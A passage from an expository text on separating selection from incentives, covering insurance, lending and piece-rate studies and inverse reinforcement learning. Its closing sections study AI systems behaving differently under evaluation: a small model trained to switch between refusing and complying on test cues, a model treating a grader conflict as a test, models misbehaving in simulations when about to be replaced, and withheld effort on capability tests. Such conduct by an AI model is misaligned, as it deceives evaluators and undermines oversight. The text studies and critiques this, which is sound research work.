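The effect is even harder to see with less detailed records. Suppose the insurer knows only how many years each driver has been insured and in how many of those years he had a claim. Let m<sub>t</sub> be the proportion of drivers with t years' experience who have never had a claim. If each driver's chance of a claim is fixed, and newer and longer-standing customers are equally risky on average, the proportion with exactly one year containing a claim must be t(m<sub>t−1</sub> − m<sub>t</sub>). For the mixture of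 5% and 15% drivers, m<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and m<sub>2</sub> is 0.8125, so 17.5% of drivers with two years' experience should have had a claim in exactly one of them. If every driver cuts his chance by a tenth after a claim, the proportion is 17.6%. An analyst would need records of hundreds of thousands of drivers to notice the difference.

### Incentives or a lesson learned

Even a clear drop in claims after an accident wouldn't prove that drivers respond to premiums. A driver may become more careful because he learned from the accident that he drives worse than he thought.

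Dionne and colleagues try to separate these explanations by also looking at how drivers change their cover. Their data come from a survey that followed drivers from 1995 to 1997 and asked about all their accidents, of which drivers had reported only about 68% to their insurers. They ran three tests, each allowing for fixed differences between drivers:

- Under moral hazard, a driver whose past accidents have raised his premium should have fewer accidents. Learning can produce the same pattern.
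- Under moral hazard, a driver who had comprehensive cover last year should have more accidents this year, partly because changing cover is a nuisance and most drivers keep what they have. Learning works against this pattern, so finding it is stronger evidence of moral hazard.
- A driver who learns from an accident that he is a bad risk, before his insurer does, should buy more cover.

The tests were first tried on simulated drivers, with moral hazard and learning switched on and off, and they detected each one when it was present. Without an allowance for fixed differences between drivers, the test based on premiums no longer detected the moral hazard built into the simulation.

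Among real drivers, those with less than 15 years' experience showed moral hazard on both tests, although the evidence from premiums (p = 0.08) was weaker than the evidence from past cover (p = 0.03). Those with less than five years' experience also showed signs of learning (p = 0.05). Drivers with more than 15 years' experience showed neither moral hazard nor learning.

The result for experienced drivers may partly reflect French pricing. A driver's premium can't fall below half the standard rate, and the vast majority of drivers with more than 20 years' experience have reached that floor. A first at-fault accident doesn't raise the premium of a driver at the floor, so their premiums vary little, which limits what the first test can detect. But the test based on past cover found no moral hazard among them either.

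Dionne and colleagues can't explain why they found moral hazard among less experienced drivers when Abbring and colleagues found so little. Dionne and colleagues had more years of data and knew more about the drivers' contracts, but they relied on specific formulas for how accidents and cover depend on the past, which could be wrong. Abbring and colleagues assumed less but may have had too little statistical power to detect changes in events as rare as accidents. An earlier version of the Dionne study, *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection in Automobile Insurance*, reported that the result depends crucially on how the analyst models this dependence on the past. Similar studies in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands have found moral hazard.

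### Loans with a surprise interest rate

Lenders face both selection and incentive problems. Borrowers who accept a high interest rate may be riskier to begin with, and the high rate also gives them less reason to work at repaying, since they keep less of what they earn. Randomising the rate doesn't separate these effects if borrowers see it before applying, because the rate then affects both who borrows and how they behave.

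Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated selection from incentives by having a lender change the terms after borrowers had agreed to them. The lender was a South African company that made small, unsecured loans, typically at 200% annual interest. Its median loan was about $150, roughly a third of the borrower's monthly income. In 2003 it wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records.

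1. Each letter offered a randomly chosen monthly rate, between 3.25% and the client's usual rate, which for most clients was 11.75%.
2. Clients who wanted a loan applied at a branch. A loan officer decided whether to approve them, and how much they could borrow, without regard to the experimental rates.
3. Software then revealed the rate that the client would actually pay. In 41% of cases it was lower than the rate in the letter.
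4. Once the paperwork was complete, the branch manager told a randomly chosen 47% of clients that they would keep the new rate on any further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

Of the clients who received letters, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. The later terms seem to have surprised clients, because the terms were unrelated to who applied and no approved applicant turned down a loan. Only about 3% of those who received a lower rate than expected changed how much they borrowed.

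The design allows three comparisons. The rates in this table are examples.

| Borrowers compared | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted 11% but pay 7%, and accepted 7% and pay 7%** | The offer that attracted them | Selection |
| **Accepted 11% and pay 11%, and accepted 11% but pay 7%** | The rate they pay now | Response to the current rate |
| **Same offer and same current rate, with and without the promise** | The reward for repaying | Response to future terms |

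Karlan and Zinman measured default in three ways. The effects below are in percentage points. For the two rates, they are the effects of raising the monthly rate by one point.

| | Average | Promise of future low rates | Rate charged | Rate offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of debt past due** | 9% | −1.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Share of months in arrears** | 22% | −2.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| **Loans in collection** | 12% | −2.5 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

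The promise of a future discount, which left current repayments unchanged, cut default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure, and larger discounts worked better. This is the clearest evidence of moral hazard in the experiment. The rate charged had a weaker effect, which was marginally significant only for months in arrears. That effect is also harder to interpret, because a lower rate means smaller repayments, which a borrower may find easier to meet without trying harder.

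None of the effects of the offered rate was statistically significant, so the evidence for selection was weak. But the experiment didn't measure selection precisely enough to tell whether it was important. The lender's discounts averaged 3.5 points off the monthly rate. If the estimate for loans in collection is right, raising the offered rate by that much would put about 2.5 more borrowers in every hundred into collection, which is as large as the effect of the promise.

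The borrowers were also people the lender already knew, with good records. Karlan and Zinman expect more adverse selection among new clients, but they couldn't test this because only one person borrowed when the lender wrote to 3,000 strangers from a purchased list.

The experiment also could not show what borrowers did differently to avoid default. Borrowers with the promise may have worked longer hours, spent less on other things, or repaid money they could have withheld. "Effort" here covers anything a borrower does that affects repayment.

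### Piece rates at Safelite

An employer who changes how she pays people may change both how hard they work and who works for her. Safelite, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes John Barlow, one of the executives responsible for the change. Barlow pointed out that fitting a windscreen took an hour plus travel, and wanted to know what installers who fitted two and a half in an eight-hour day did with the rest of their time. He was inferring low effort from low output, but hourly pay might also have attracted slower installers.

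*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) separates selection from incentives using 19 months of records on 3,707 installers at Safelite. The company gradually introduced a scheme that paid them about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Because the change was gradual, Lazear could observe many of the same people under both the old and new schemes.

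Suppose a branch has two installers, who fit two and three windscreens a day. Piece rates lead each to fit 20% more, or 2.4 and 3.6. The slower one then leaves, and a new installer who fits 4 a day takes his place. Average output has risen 52%, from 2.5 to 3.8, but piece rates made each of the original installers only 20% more productive.

After controlling for month and year, Lazear found that log output was 0.36 higher under piece rates. The difference was 0.20 when he compared each installer only with himself, so he attributed about five ninths of the gain to incentives. He described these figures as gains of 36% and 20%, but the exact conversions are about 43% and 22%. The published version of his paper reports a total gain of 44%, about half of it from incentives.

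The remainder need not come entirely from a better workforce. If Safelite had moved its best installers to piece rates first, that would also have raised the 0.36 without affecting the 0.20. Lazear therefore looked for direct evidence of a change in the workforce. After the switch, installers' monthly probability of leaving rose by about 0.7 percentage points overall, but the most productive became less likely to leave relative to the others. New recruits fitted 3.00 windscreens a day, compared with 3.17 for installers hired under hourly pay. Lazear argues that the new recruits were probably better, because their inexperience should have reduced their output by more than this difference.

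Output and sick leave improved for different reasons, so a manager who assumed a single cause would have been wrong about one of them. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60%, nearly all because of changes in who worked there. Individual installers took about as much sick leave as before.

Comparing each installer's output under the two pay schemes removes fixed differences in ability, but not the effects of other changes. Safelite had new management, and it didn't choose at random which areas would switch first. Lazear's adjustment for month and year accounts for company-wide improvements, but not for any that reached a particular area at the same time as the new pay scheme. He also considered whether the scheme's novelty had only temporarily raised effort. The gain instead grew during the first year, although he concedes that this may be partly because weaker installers left.

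### Choosing a contract by how strongly one will respond

The 20% gain comes from installers who worked under both schemes. Some who couldn't raise their output may have left before the switch or soon after, and people who expected to respond strongly had more reason to join. If so, another employer who introduced piece rates and kept all her staff might see a smaller gain.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, using data on which health plans employees at a single firm chose and how much medical care they used. They use *selection on moral hazard* to mean that people choose insurance partly according to how much it will change their behaviour. They estimated a model of both decisions and found that employees differed in how strongly they responded to insurance cover, and that this affected which plan they chose.

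Suppose two employees would each buy £2,000 of treatment a year if they had to pay for it themselves. With full cover, the first still uses £2,000 of treatment, while the second uses £3,000 and values the extra treatment at £500. Full cover is therefore worth £2,000 to the first and £2,500 to the second. Their employer offers a £2,250 discount for switching to a plan with a deductible so high that they would pay for all of this treatment themselves. Only the first employee, whose use of treatment doesn't respond to cover, accepts.

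The employer may know from an earlier experiment that removing cover reduces spending on treatment by an average of £500 per employee. But spending doesn't fall at all among those who switch, so she would be wrong to apply that average to them. Einav and colleagues conclude that ignoring this kind of selection could lead to overestimates of how much a high-deductible option reduces spending. Even a perfect estimate of the average response can therefore give the wrong forecast when people choose their own contracts.

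A menu of contracts can reveal an agent's ability if ability alone determines his choice, but he may also consider how hard he will work under each contract, which makes selection hard to distinguish from incentives. Karlan and Zinman acknowledge that their comparison of offered rates has this problem. Borrowers who accept a high rate may have riskier plans, or they may expect to put less effort into repaying, and the experiment measures only the combined effect. If the riskier borrowers planned to try harder, the two effects could cancel out, and the lender would see no selection. Karlan and Zinman suggest isolating selection on risk by studying settings where effort is visible, such as firms that monitor their workers closely.

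## Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour

The manager who tested new commissions on knife salesmen didn't know how much they disliked effort, but she did know how they valued money. Sometimes an observer doesn't know what an agent wants at all. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer tries to infer the agent's reward function, a numerical description of what he is trying to achieve, from his behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Researchers reversed the problem partly so that AI systems could learn what people want by watching them. People face the same problem when they watch an AI system to find out what it is trying to do.

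### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a technician looks after one boiler, and each week he either works on it or rests. If he works, the boiler will be sound next week, and if he rests, it will be worn. He values a reward next week half as much as the same reward this week. His manager sees everything he does, and he works every week, whether the boiler is sound or worn. Here are three reward functions he might have.

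| | Wants sound boilers | Enjoys work | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boiler sound, he works** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Boiler sound, he rests** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Boiler worn, he works** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Boiler worn, he rests** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A technician who wants sound boilers gets 4 from each week in which the boiler is sound and loses 1 by working. Working today gets him 4 next week, which is worth 2 to him now, so he works. A technician who enjoys work gets 1 from working and doesn't care about the boiler, so he works too. An indifferent technician gets the same reward whatever he does, so his reward is consistent with any behaviour, including working.

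The manager also can't tell a column of numbers from the same column with every number doubled or increased by 10, because neither change affects which choice is best. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem behind this. If an agent ranks gambles consistently, his choices determine his utility function up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

The first two columns look like two different people, but they are related by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

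F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the agent's reward whenever he moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the weight he puts on the next period. Over a lifetime the additions come to

[γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + … = −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>).

The added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which he can't change, so his best behaviour stays the same. In the example, γ is 0.5. Let a sound boiler have a potential of 4 and a worn one 0. The added terms then turn the first column into the second. When the boiler is sound, working adds 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2, which turns the 3 into 1, and resting adds −4, which turns the 4 into 0. When it is worn, working adds 2, which turns the −1 into 1, and resting adds nothing.

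### What narrows the set

The manager could install a boiler that stays sound without any work. The technician who wants sound boilers would rest, while the one who enjoys work would carry on. Or she could tell the technician there is only a 40% chance he will still be looking after this boiler next week. If he wants sound boilers, a sound boiler next week is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8 to him, less than the 1 he loses by working, so again only the technician who enjoys work would carry on.

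*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how Amin and Singh (2016) divided up the ambiguity in inferring an agent's reward from his behaviour. An observer who could watch an agent behave optimally under every possible set of rules for how actions change the world would learn everything about his reward except its scale and an added constant.

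Nobody can run that many experiments, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that two may be enough if the agent chooses noisily. Their agent is more likely to choose the better of two actions when the difference in value is larger. If working is worth 1 more to the technician than resting, a standard amount of noise leads him to work in 73% of weeks. The observer can therefore infer how strongly he prefers working from how often he rests, which would be impossible if he always worked. Behaviour in a single environment still leaves the potentials unknown, but two sufficiently different environments, or two discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant. The observer also has to know how noisy the technician's choices are, because a difference of 2 with twice the noise would also lead him to work in 73% of weeks.

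Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward function. Joar Skalse and four colleagues used this idea to build a classification in 2023. For each kind of data, they asked which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same, and for each use, they asked which changes would do no harm. The data are good enough for a use if every change that leaves them the same is also harmless for that use.

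| What the observer doesn't know | Harmless for | Matters for |
|---|---|---|
| **An added constant** | Predicting choices among tasks | Predicting whether he will quit |
| **The scale** | Predicting choices among gambles | Deciding how much to pay him |
| **The potentials** | Finding the best behaviour under any rules, at the same discount rate | Finding it at another discount rate |
| **Rewards for events that never happen** | The same environment | A new environment |

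The last row shows why the new boiler was informative. With the old boiler, the technician could never rest and still find it sound the following week. He would prefer such a week to working if he wants sound boilers, but not if he enjoys work, so we can't tell from his record with the old boiler which of these is his objective.

### Aims and competence

All this assumes that the technician is reasonably good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer knows the behaviour, π, perfectly and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

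Suppose the technician works every week he has the old boiler and rests when he has the new one. He may want sound boilers and be good at getting them, or he may want worn boilers and always do the worst thing for that aim. Observing him with more boilers won't distinguish these two explanations, because a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act alike in every environment. He may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Any reward function fits his behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces his policy π regardless.

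This ambiguity doesn't matter to a manager who only wants to predict what the agent will do, but it matters a great deal if she builds a robot to get him what he wants. If the robot had the sign of his reward function wrong, it would try to ruin boilers. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show how bad this can be. Whatever the robot does, it falls short of the best behaviour under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall, and the manager can't rule that reward function out without an assumption about the agent's planner.

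### Whether simplicity settles it

A man who is perfectly wrong about everything sounds like a hypothesis that Occam's razor should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the razor doesn't work here:

1. Anyone who has a pair can get the behaviour by applying p to R, which takes almost no extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
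2. The technician who wants nothing and follows a routine takes only the behaviour plus a few lines of code. That explanation is therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both signs takes only a few more lines, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).
4. The pair that a sensible person would accept contains information that isn't in the behaviour, so it is more complex than the routine.

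The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is informal. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of their choices has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

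The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the shortest program that generates someone's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. Describing the person as following a routine would take that program plus a few more lines, so the sensible explanation would be slightly shorter. The argument may also prove too much. Any history of the universe fits a "law" that lists everything that happens, with no need for initial conditions, yet physicists still use simplicity to separate laws from initial conditions.

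The best answer to both objections is that people probably don't have a reward function in their heads. The shortest program for human behaviour might describe neurons and upbringing without separating aims from skill. It is less clear what to expect of an AI system trained on an explicit reward. Levine warns that such systems often don't adopt the training reward as their goal, especially in situations unlike those in training.

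Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of reversed signs remains. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting probability, a ten-bit difference in length between the two versions makes the shorter one about a thousand times more probable at the start. But which version is shorter can depend on the programming language, and the technician's behaviour gives no reason to choose one language over another.

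Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that she can't learn these from behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's aims, so people must share some of these assumptions. Economists make one when they suppose that an agent does what is best for himself. A fairly modest assumption, such as that technicians don't hate money, may be enough to determine the sign of the objective.

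### Goals and beliefs

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it believes. Levine gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A can cure only patients with the condition and treatment B only those without it. An observer varies the share of patients who have the condition, and the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches 40%. If the agent cares only about cures, it must believe that 0.4 times A's success rate equals 0.6 times B's, which means it believes A is 1.5 times as effective in patients with the condition as B is in patients without it.

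But an agent that thinks the treatments are equally effective, and values a cure with A 1.5 times as much, would switch at the same point. Without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both an agent's goal and its beliefs from any amount of behaviour. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that if the observer knows the agent's utility, and the agent does nearly as well as possible under enough such changes, the observer can infer from its choices approximately how it thinks the relevant part of the world works.

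In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an AI system in a new environment. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever maximises expected utility in that model. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its model is correct about the effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer sees those decisions, their results and the utility they produced.

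In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. X always works for those patients and Y works for half of them. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The paper gives two causal models that make identical predictions for the training patients but different ones for the new patients.

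| | Success in training | New patients, first model | New patients, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| **Y** | 40% | 20% | 80% |

An AI system with the first model would choose X for the new patients, and one with the second would choose Y. The observer can't tell which model the system has, even though she knows its objective and has seen everything it did in training.

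The observer can still put limits on what the system believes. The 40% of patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway should respond as they did in training, and the other 60% could respond in any way. So the system must believe that X will work for between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and Y for between 20% and 80%. X's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, X would have had the higher success rate in every model that fits, and the observer could have predicted the choice.

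Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are the tightest that can be inferred from behaviour when the observer knows exactly what has changed. Watching the system in several environments tightens them. If the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision. The observer can also never tell from behaviour whether the system considers its decisions fair, if fairness means that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

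These results mostly assume that the observer can measure the system's utility. In a short extension, Bellot and colleagues suppose that the system instead pursues its own idea of health, which differs from the result the doctors measure. If at least 90% of the doctors' successes also count as successes by the system's standard, X's advantage lies between −64 and +82 points. If the observer assumes no connection between the two standards, the advantage can be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. The observer has to get the 90% figure from a source other than the system's behaviour.

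### Learning what an agent wants by paying him

A principal can learn more about an agent's objective by changing what each action pays. Suppose the manager can see which test the technician does on each boiler but not what the tests cost him. A part test actually costs him 3 units and a full test 4. The manager offers to pay only for a full test. The technician accepts 6 units, refuses 3, accepts 4.5 and refuses 3.75. She now knows that a full test costs him between 3.75 and 4.5 units more than doing nothing, and each further offer can halve that range.

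Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, analyse this problem for any number of actions. From each choice, the principal learns that the agent found the chosen action at least as good as every other, counting the payments offered. They prove that random offers eventually let her rule out every wrong set of rewards, except those that differ from the true rewards by the same amount for every action, provided that she can offer enough to change his choice. That difference doesn't matter when she is choosing which action to pay for, but to find out when he would quit, she has to include quitting among the actions.

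The payments also determine the scale of the technician's objective, since they show how much each action is worth to him in money. They determine its sign only if we assume he likes money, because a technician who hated money and always did the opposite of what he wanted would accept the same offers.

The principal in Dogan and colleagues' model sees every action, but *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) considers one who sees only outcomes. Each contract divides the possible types into those who find high effort worthwhile and those who don't, and she varies the contract to learn where the dividing line should be.

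An agent's objective is harder to infer when he is still learning what he likes, because he may refuse an action only because he had bad luck the last time he tried it. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) covers agents who initially know no more about their own rewards than the principal does. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) adds agents who sometimes try an action just to see what happens. The principal has to know an upper limit on how often they do this, and the limit must fall over time. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows what actions cost the agent and tries to learn which model of the world the agent believes, from a finite list.

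### Agents who know that the principal is learning

The technician answered each offer honestly, but he could have done better by refusing 4.5. Dogan and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the principal. An honest agent takes the second action without payment, so he gets 4 and she gets 8. If he instead behaves from the start as though the third action were worth 9.5 to him, she pays him 5.5 to take the second, so he ends up with 9.5 and she gets 2.5. His record is identical to that of an honest agent with different tastes, so she can't use it to detect the deception. An AI system that behaves differently under testing poses a related problem. Dogan and colleagues think that few agents know enough about the principal's rewards and methods to extract the maximum this way.

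Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, work out how much an agent could gain by misleading a principal who suspects nothing. Suppose a repair is worth £180 to the manager and costs the technician £30, but he behaves as if his only options were doing nothing and doing a repair that costs him £180. She concludes that she can't get a repair for less than £180, and if she is willing to break even, he keeps the whole surplus of £150. If she can check his costs, he can't make them up, but he can hide his efficient methods or actually waste effort. Deng and Li prove that he can still secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of the largest possible surplus, so at least about £55 in this example.

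A principal who knows about this danger can respond by learning more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study agents who value each round γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the principal ignores everything she sees for D rounds, a lie today can't help the agent until then. When his payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, all the later rounds together are worth at most

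γ<sup>D</sup> + γ<sup>D+1</sup> + … = γ<sup>D</sup>/(1 − γ),

so he will never give up more than that today in order to mislead her. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, the limit is about 0.05. It is a temporary version of the promise that would have solved the regulator's ratcheting problem, to ignore what a firm's first choice revealed.

The agent may still mislead the principal when two actions are almost equally good for him, because he loses little by choosing the worse one. His choices are therefore least reliable near the points where he would switch actions, which are the points she is trying to find. To handle this, Haghtalab and colleagues combine delays with learning methods that tolerate errors near those points.

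Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use delays in a harder setting. The agent has a new private type in each round. The principal announces a policy for responding to each report of his type, and the agent then reports, truthfully or not, and takes an action. She observes only his reports and her own rewards, not his actions. By varying the policy, she can work out which of her responses each type prefers, much as the earlier offers narrowed down the cost of a full test. She learns each type's reward except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects which policies make honest reporting worthwhile.

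Wu and colleagues compare the principal's results with the best she could do against a short-sighted agent if she knew everything from the start. Her total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so her average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. She can achieve this without learning what the agent does in any round, because she only needs to know how he ranks her responses.

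The delay has to grow with the agent's patience. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds gives no protection, and the principal has to wait about 756 rounds to bring the limit back down to 0.05. As γ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without bound.

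## AI agents that behave differently when tested

The agents in the last section could mislead a principal only by giving something up, such as an offer they would have liked to accept. An AI system that can tell a test from real use may be able to mislead her without such a sacrifice, by behaving well on the tests and differently afterwards. Two 2026 papers explicitly treat AI systems as agents in the economic sense.

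Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, treat a language model as the principal when it splits a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the answers. The other models have read material that this supervising model hasn't, and they usually return their answers without the reasoning behind them. The supervisor also can't learn much from the billions of numbers that determine how each model behaves, because they are so hard to interpret. These gaps matter only if the other models' aims differ from the supervisor's, as Rauba and colleagues suspect they sometimes will. They cite simulations in which leading models misbehaved after learning that they were about to be replaced.

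*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies the idea of an employment contract to personal agents, which work for one person over a long period and keep an account, a mailbox and a memory. Instead of paying wages, the software that runs the agent adjusts, based on the agent's verified record, how large a model it uses, how long it can think, which tools it can use and how often someone checks its work.

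### Which assumptions carry over

The property manager knew that her technician liked money, but nobody knows a language model's goals with the same confidence. Its developers know what they rewarded in training, but that reward may not have become the model's goal, and the model's behaviour may fit many different goals.

Su tested whether mentioning a reward improves a model's performance. On 60 tasks, a model succeeded 90% of the time with neutral instructions and 87% when told that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62), and only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement. Su argues that words are not a real incentive if they change neither what an agent can do nor what it gains. The bonus didn't exist, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore incentives.

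In the standard model, effort is unpleasant for the agent, so he needs a reason to work hard. A language model that works longer uses more time and electricity, but its operator bears that cost. Su's simulations assume that effort lowers the agent's payoff. A language model might still have a reason to do badly if a good result would lead to something it tends to avoid, such as further training.

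The manager also knew how often repairs would hold if the technician was diligent, and how often they would hold if he idled. A developer can run the same model on the same task thousands of times, so she can measure its success rate more precisely than most employers could measure a worker's. But this only gives her the rate for the effort the model actually made. She can't look up its rate at full effort, and the results of earlier models may be a poor guide to what a new one can do.

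Finally, the technician's contract covered every job, so he had the same reason to be diligent on all of them. Developers rely heavily on tests, which a model may recognise. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example involving OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model learned from its prompt that the user wanted code in one style and the program grading the code wanted another. It treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. (The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.)

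### What a clean test record proves

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats the testing of AI systems as an identification problem. Let θ be a hypothesis about a system's aims or values, which determines how it would behave in every possible situation. A test procedure E lets the tester observe a finite set of interactions, H<sub>E</sub>. The system may also have some information z that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

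π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h, z).

The system has *evaluation awareness* if these probabilities depend on z, whether or not it understands what a test is. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under E if no other hypothesis produces the same distribution of observations. This is the usual definition of identification, applied to a single value of θ.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
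2. Some of the possible hypotheses make the system's behaviour depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, produce the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour somewhere outside it.

No test of behaviour under E can then distinguish θ from θ′. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of any test record as a product of the tester's moves and the system's responses, averaged over the cues that occur in tests. Every term is the same for θ and θ′, so each possible record has the same probability under both.

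The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already supposes that the two hypotheses agree on the test and differ elsewhere. The proof doesn't need the second assumption. The same problem arises with a calculator that fails only on numbers longer than any its makers tried, even though it has no awareness of being tested. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and illustrative, which seems right.

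Evaluation awareness defeats the usual solution to this problem, which is random testing. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 tasks at random from those a system will face in real use, and the system can't tell which ones she is watching. If it behaves well on all of them, she can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one task in a thousand, even if she knows nothing about its aims. But if the system can recognise her tests, the same results put no limit on how often it misbehaves the rest of the time.

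Suppose the property manager learns how a repair turned out only if she inspects it, and she parks her van outside during the repairs she will inspect. A technician who is diligent only when he sees the van has the same record as one who is always diligent. Inspecting more repairs doesn't help her tell them apart, but parking out of sight might.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a system can behave when its cues are poor. Suppose half of all interactions are tests. Let I be the *mutual information* between what the system observes and whether it is being tested, which measures how much the observations reveal. The probability of any given behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most

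√(2I).

If the system has only a cue that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), so the limit is 10 percentage points. A system that sabotaged its work whenever this cue pointed to real use would also do so in 45% of tests, so the tests would expose it. If the cue is right 99% of the time, the formula gives a limit above 100 points, which is too high to rule anything out.

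In a simulated example, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but are present only half the time in real use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

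### A language model that responds to a test cue

Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It answers each request with the label "refuse" if its instructions contain wording that signals a test, and "comply" if they contain wording that signals ordinary use. It gave the right label every time on requests it hadn't seen in training. A tester who always used the original test wording would see only refusals, and couldn't distinguish this model from one that refuses everything.

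When Santos-Grueiro reworded the signals without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of cases, it gave neither label. When it did give one, it almost always refused, in all 458 cases where the new wording signalled a test and in 501 of the 502 where it signalled ordinary use. The model seems to have learned to recognise particular phrases rather than tests in general. Without those phrases, it behaved much the same in both situations, so a tester who varied her wording would have noticed that something was wrong. Santos-Grueiro interprets the result as uncertainty about which of its two policies the model will follow, but the explanation based on phrases seems simpler.

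The experiment proves that a language model can be indistinguishable from a safer one under a fixed test. Santos-Grueiro also argues that the switch in behaviour between testing and normal use was easy to produce, in reply to people who expect training to favour simpler behaviour that doesn't depend on being tested. But the training directly rewarded the switch, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would learn one when nobody was trying to teach it.

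Neither the theorem nor the experiment is evidence that any deployed model hides an aim, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim otherwise. As with the two kinds of technician whose repairs held 60% of the time, a clean record doesn't change a tester's odds between a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only on tests. To change those odds, she needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as the model's behaviour after release. A failed test, however, can prove that a model misbehaves.

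### Inability or withheld effort

A poor test score is ambiguous, like the record of the technician whose repairs held 60% of the time. A model that fails a test of hacking skills may lack the skills or may not be using them. The difference matters to a developer deciding which safeguards the model needs.

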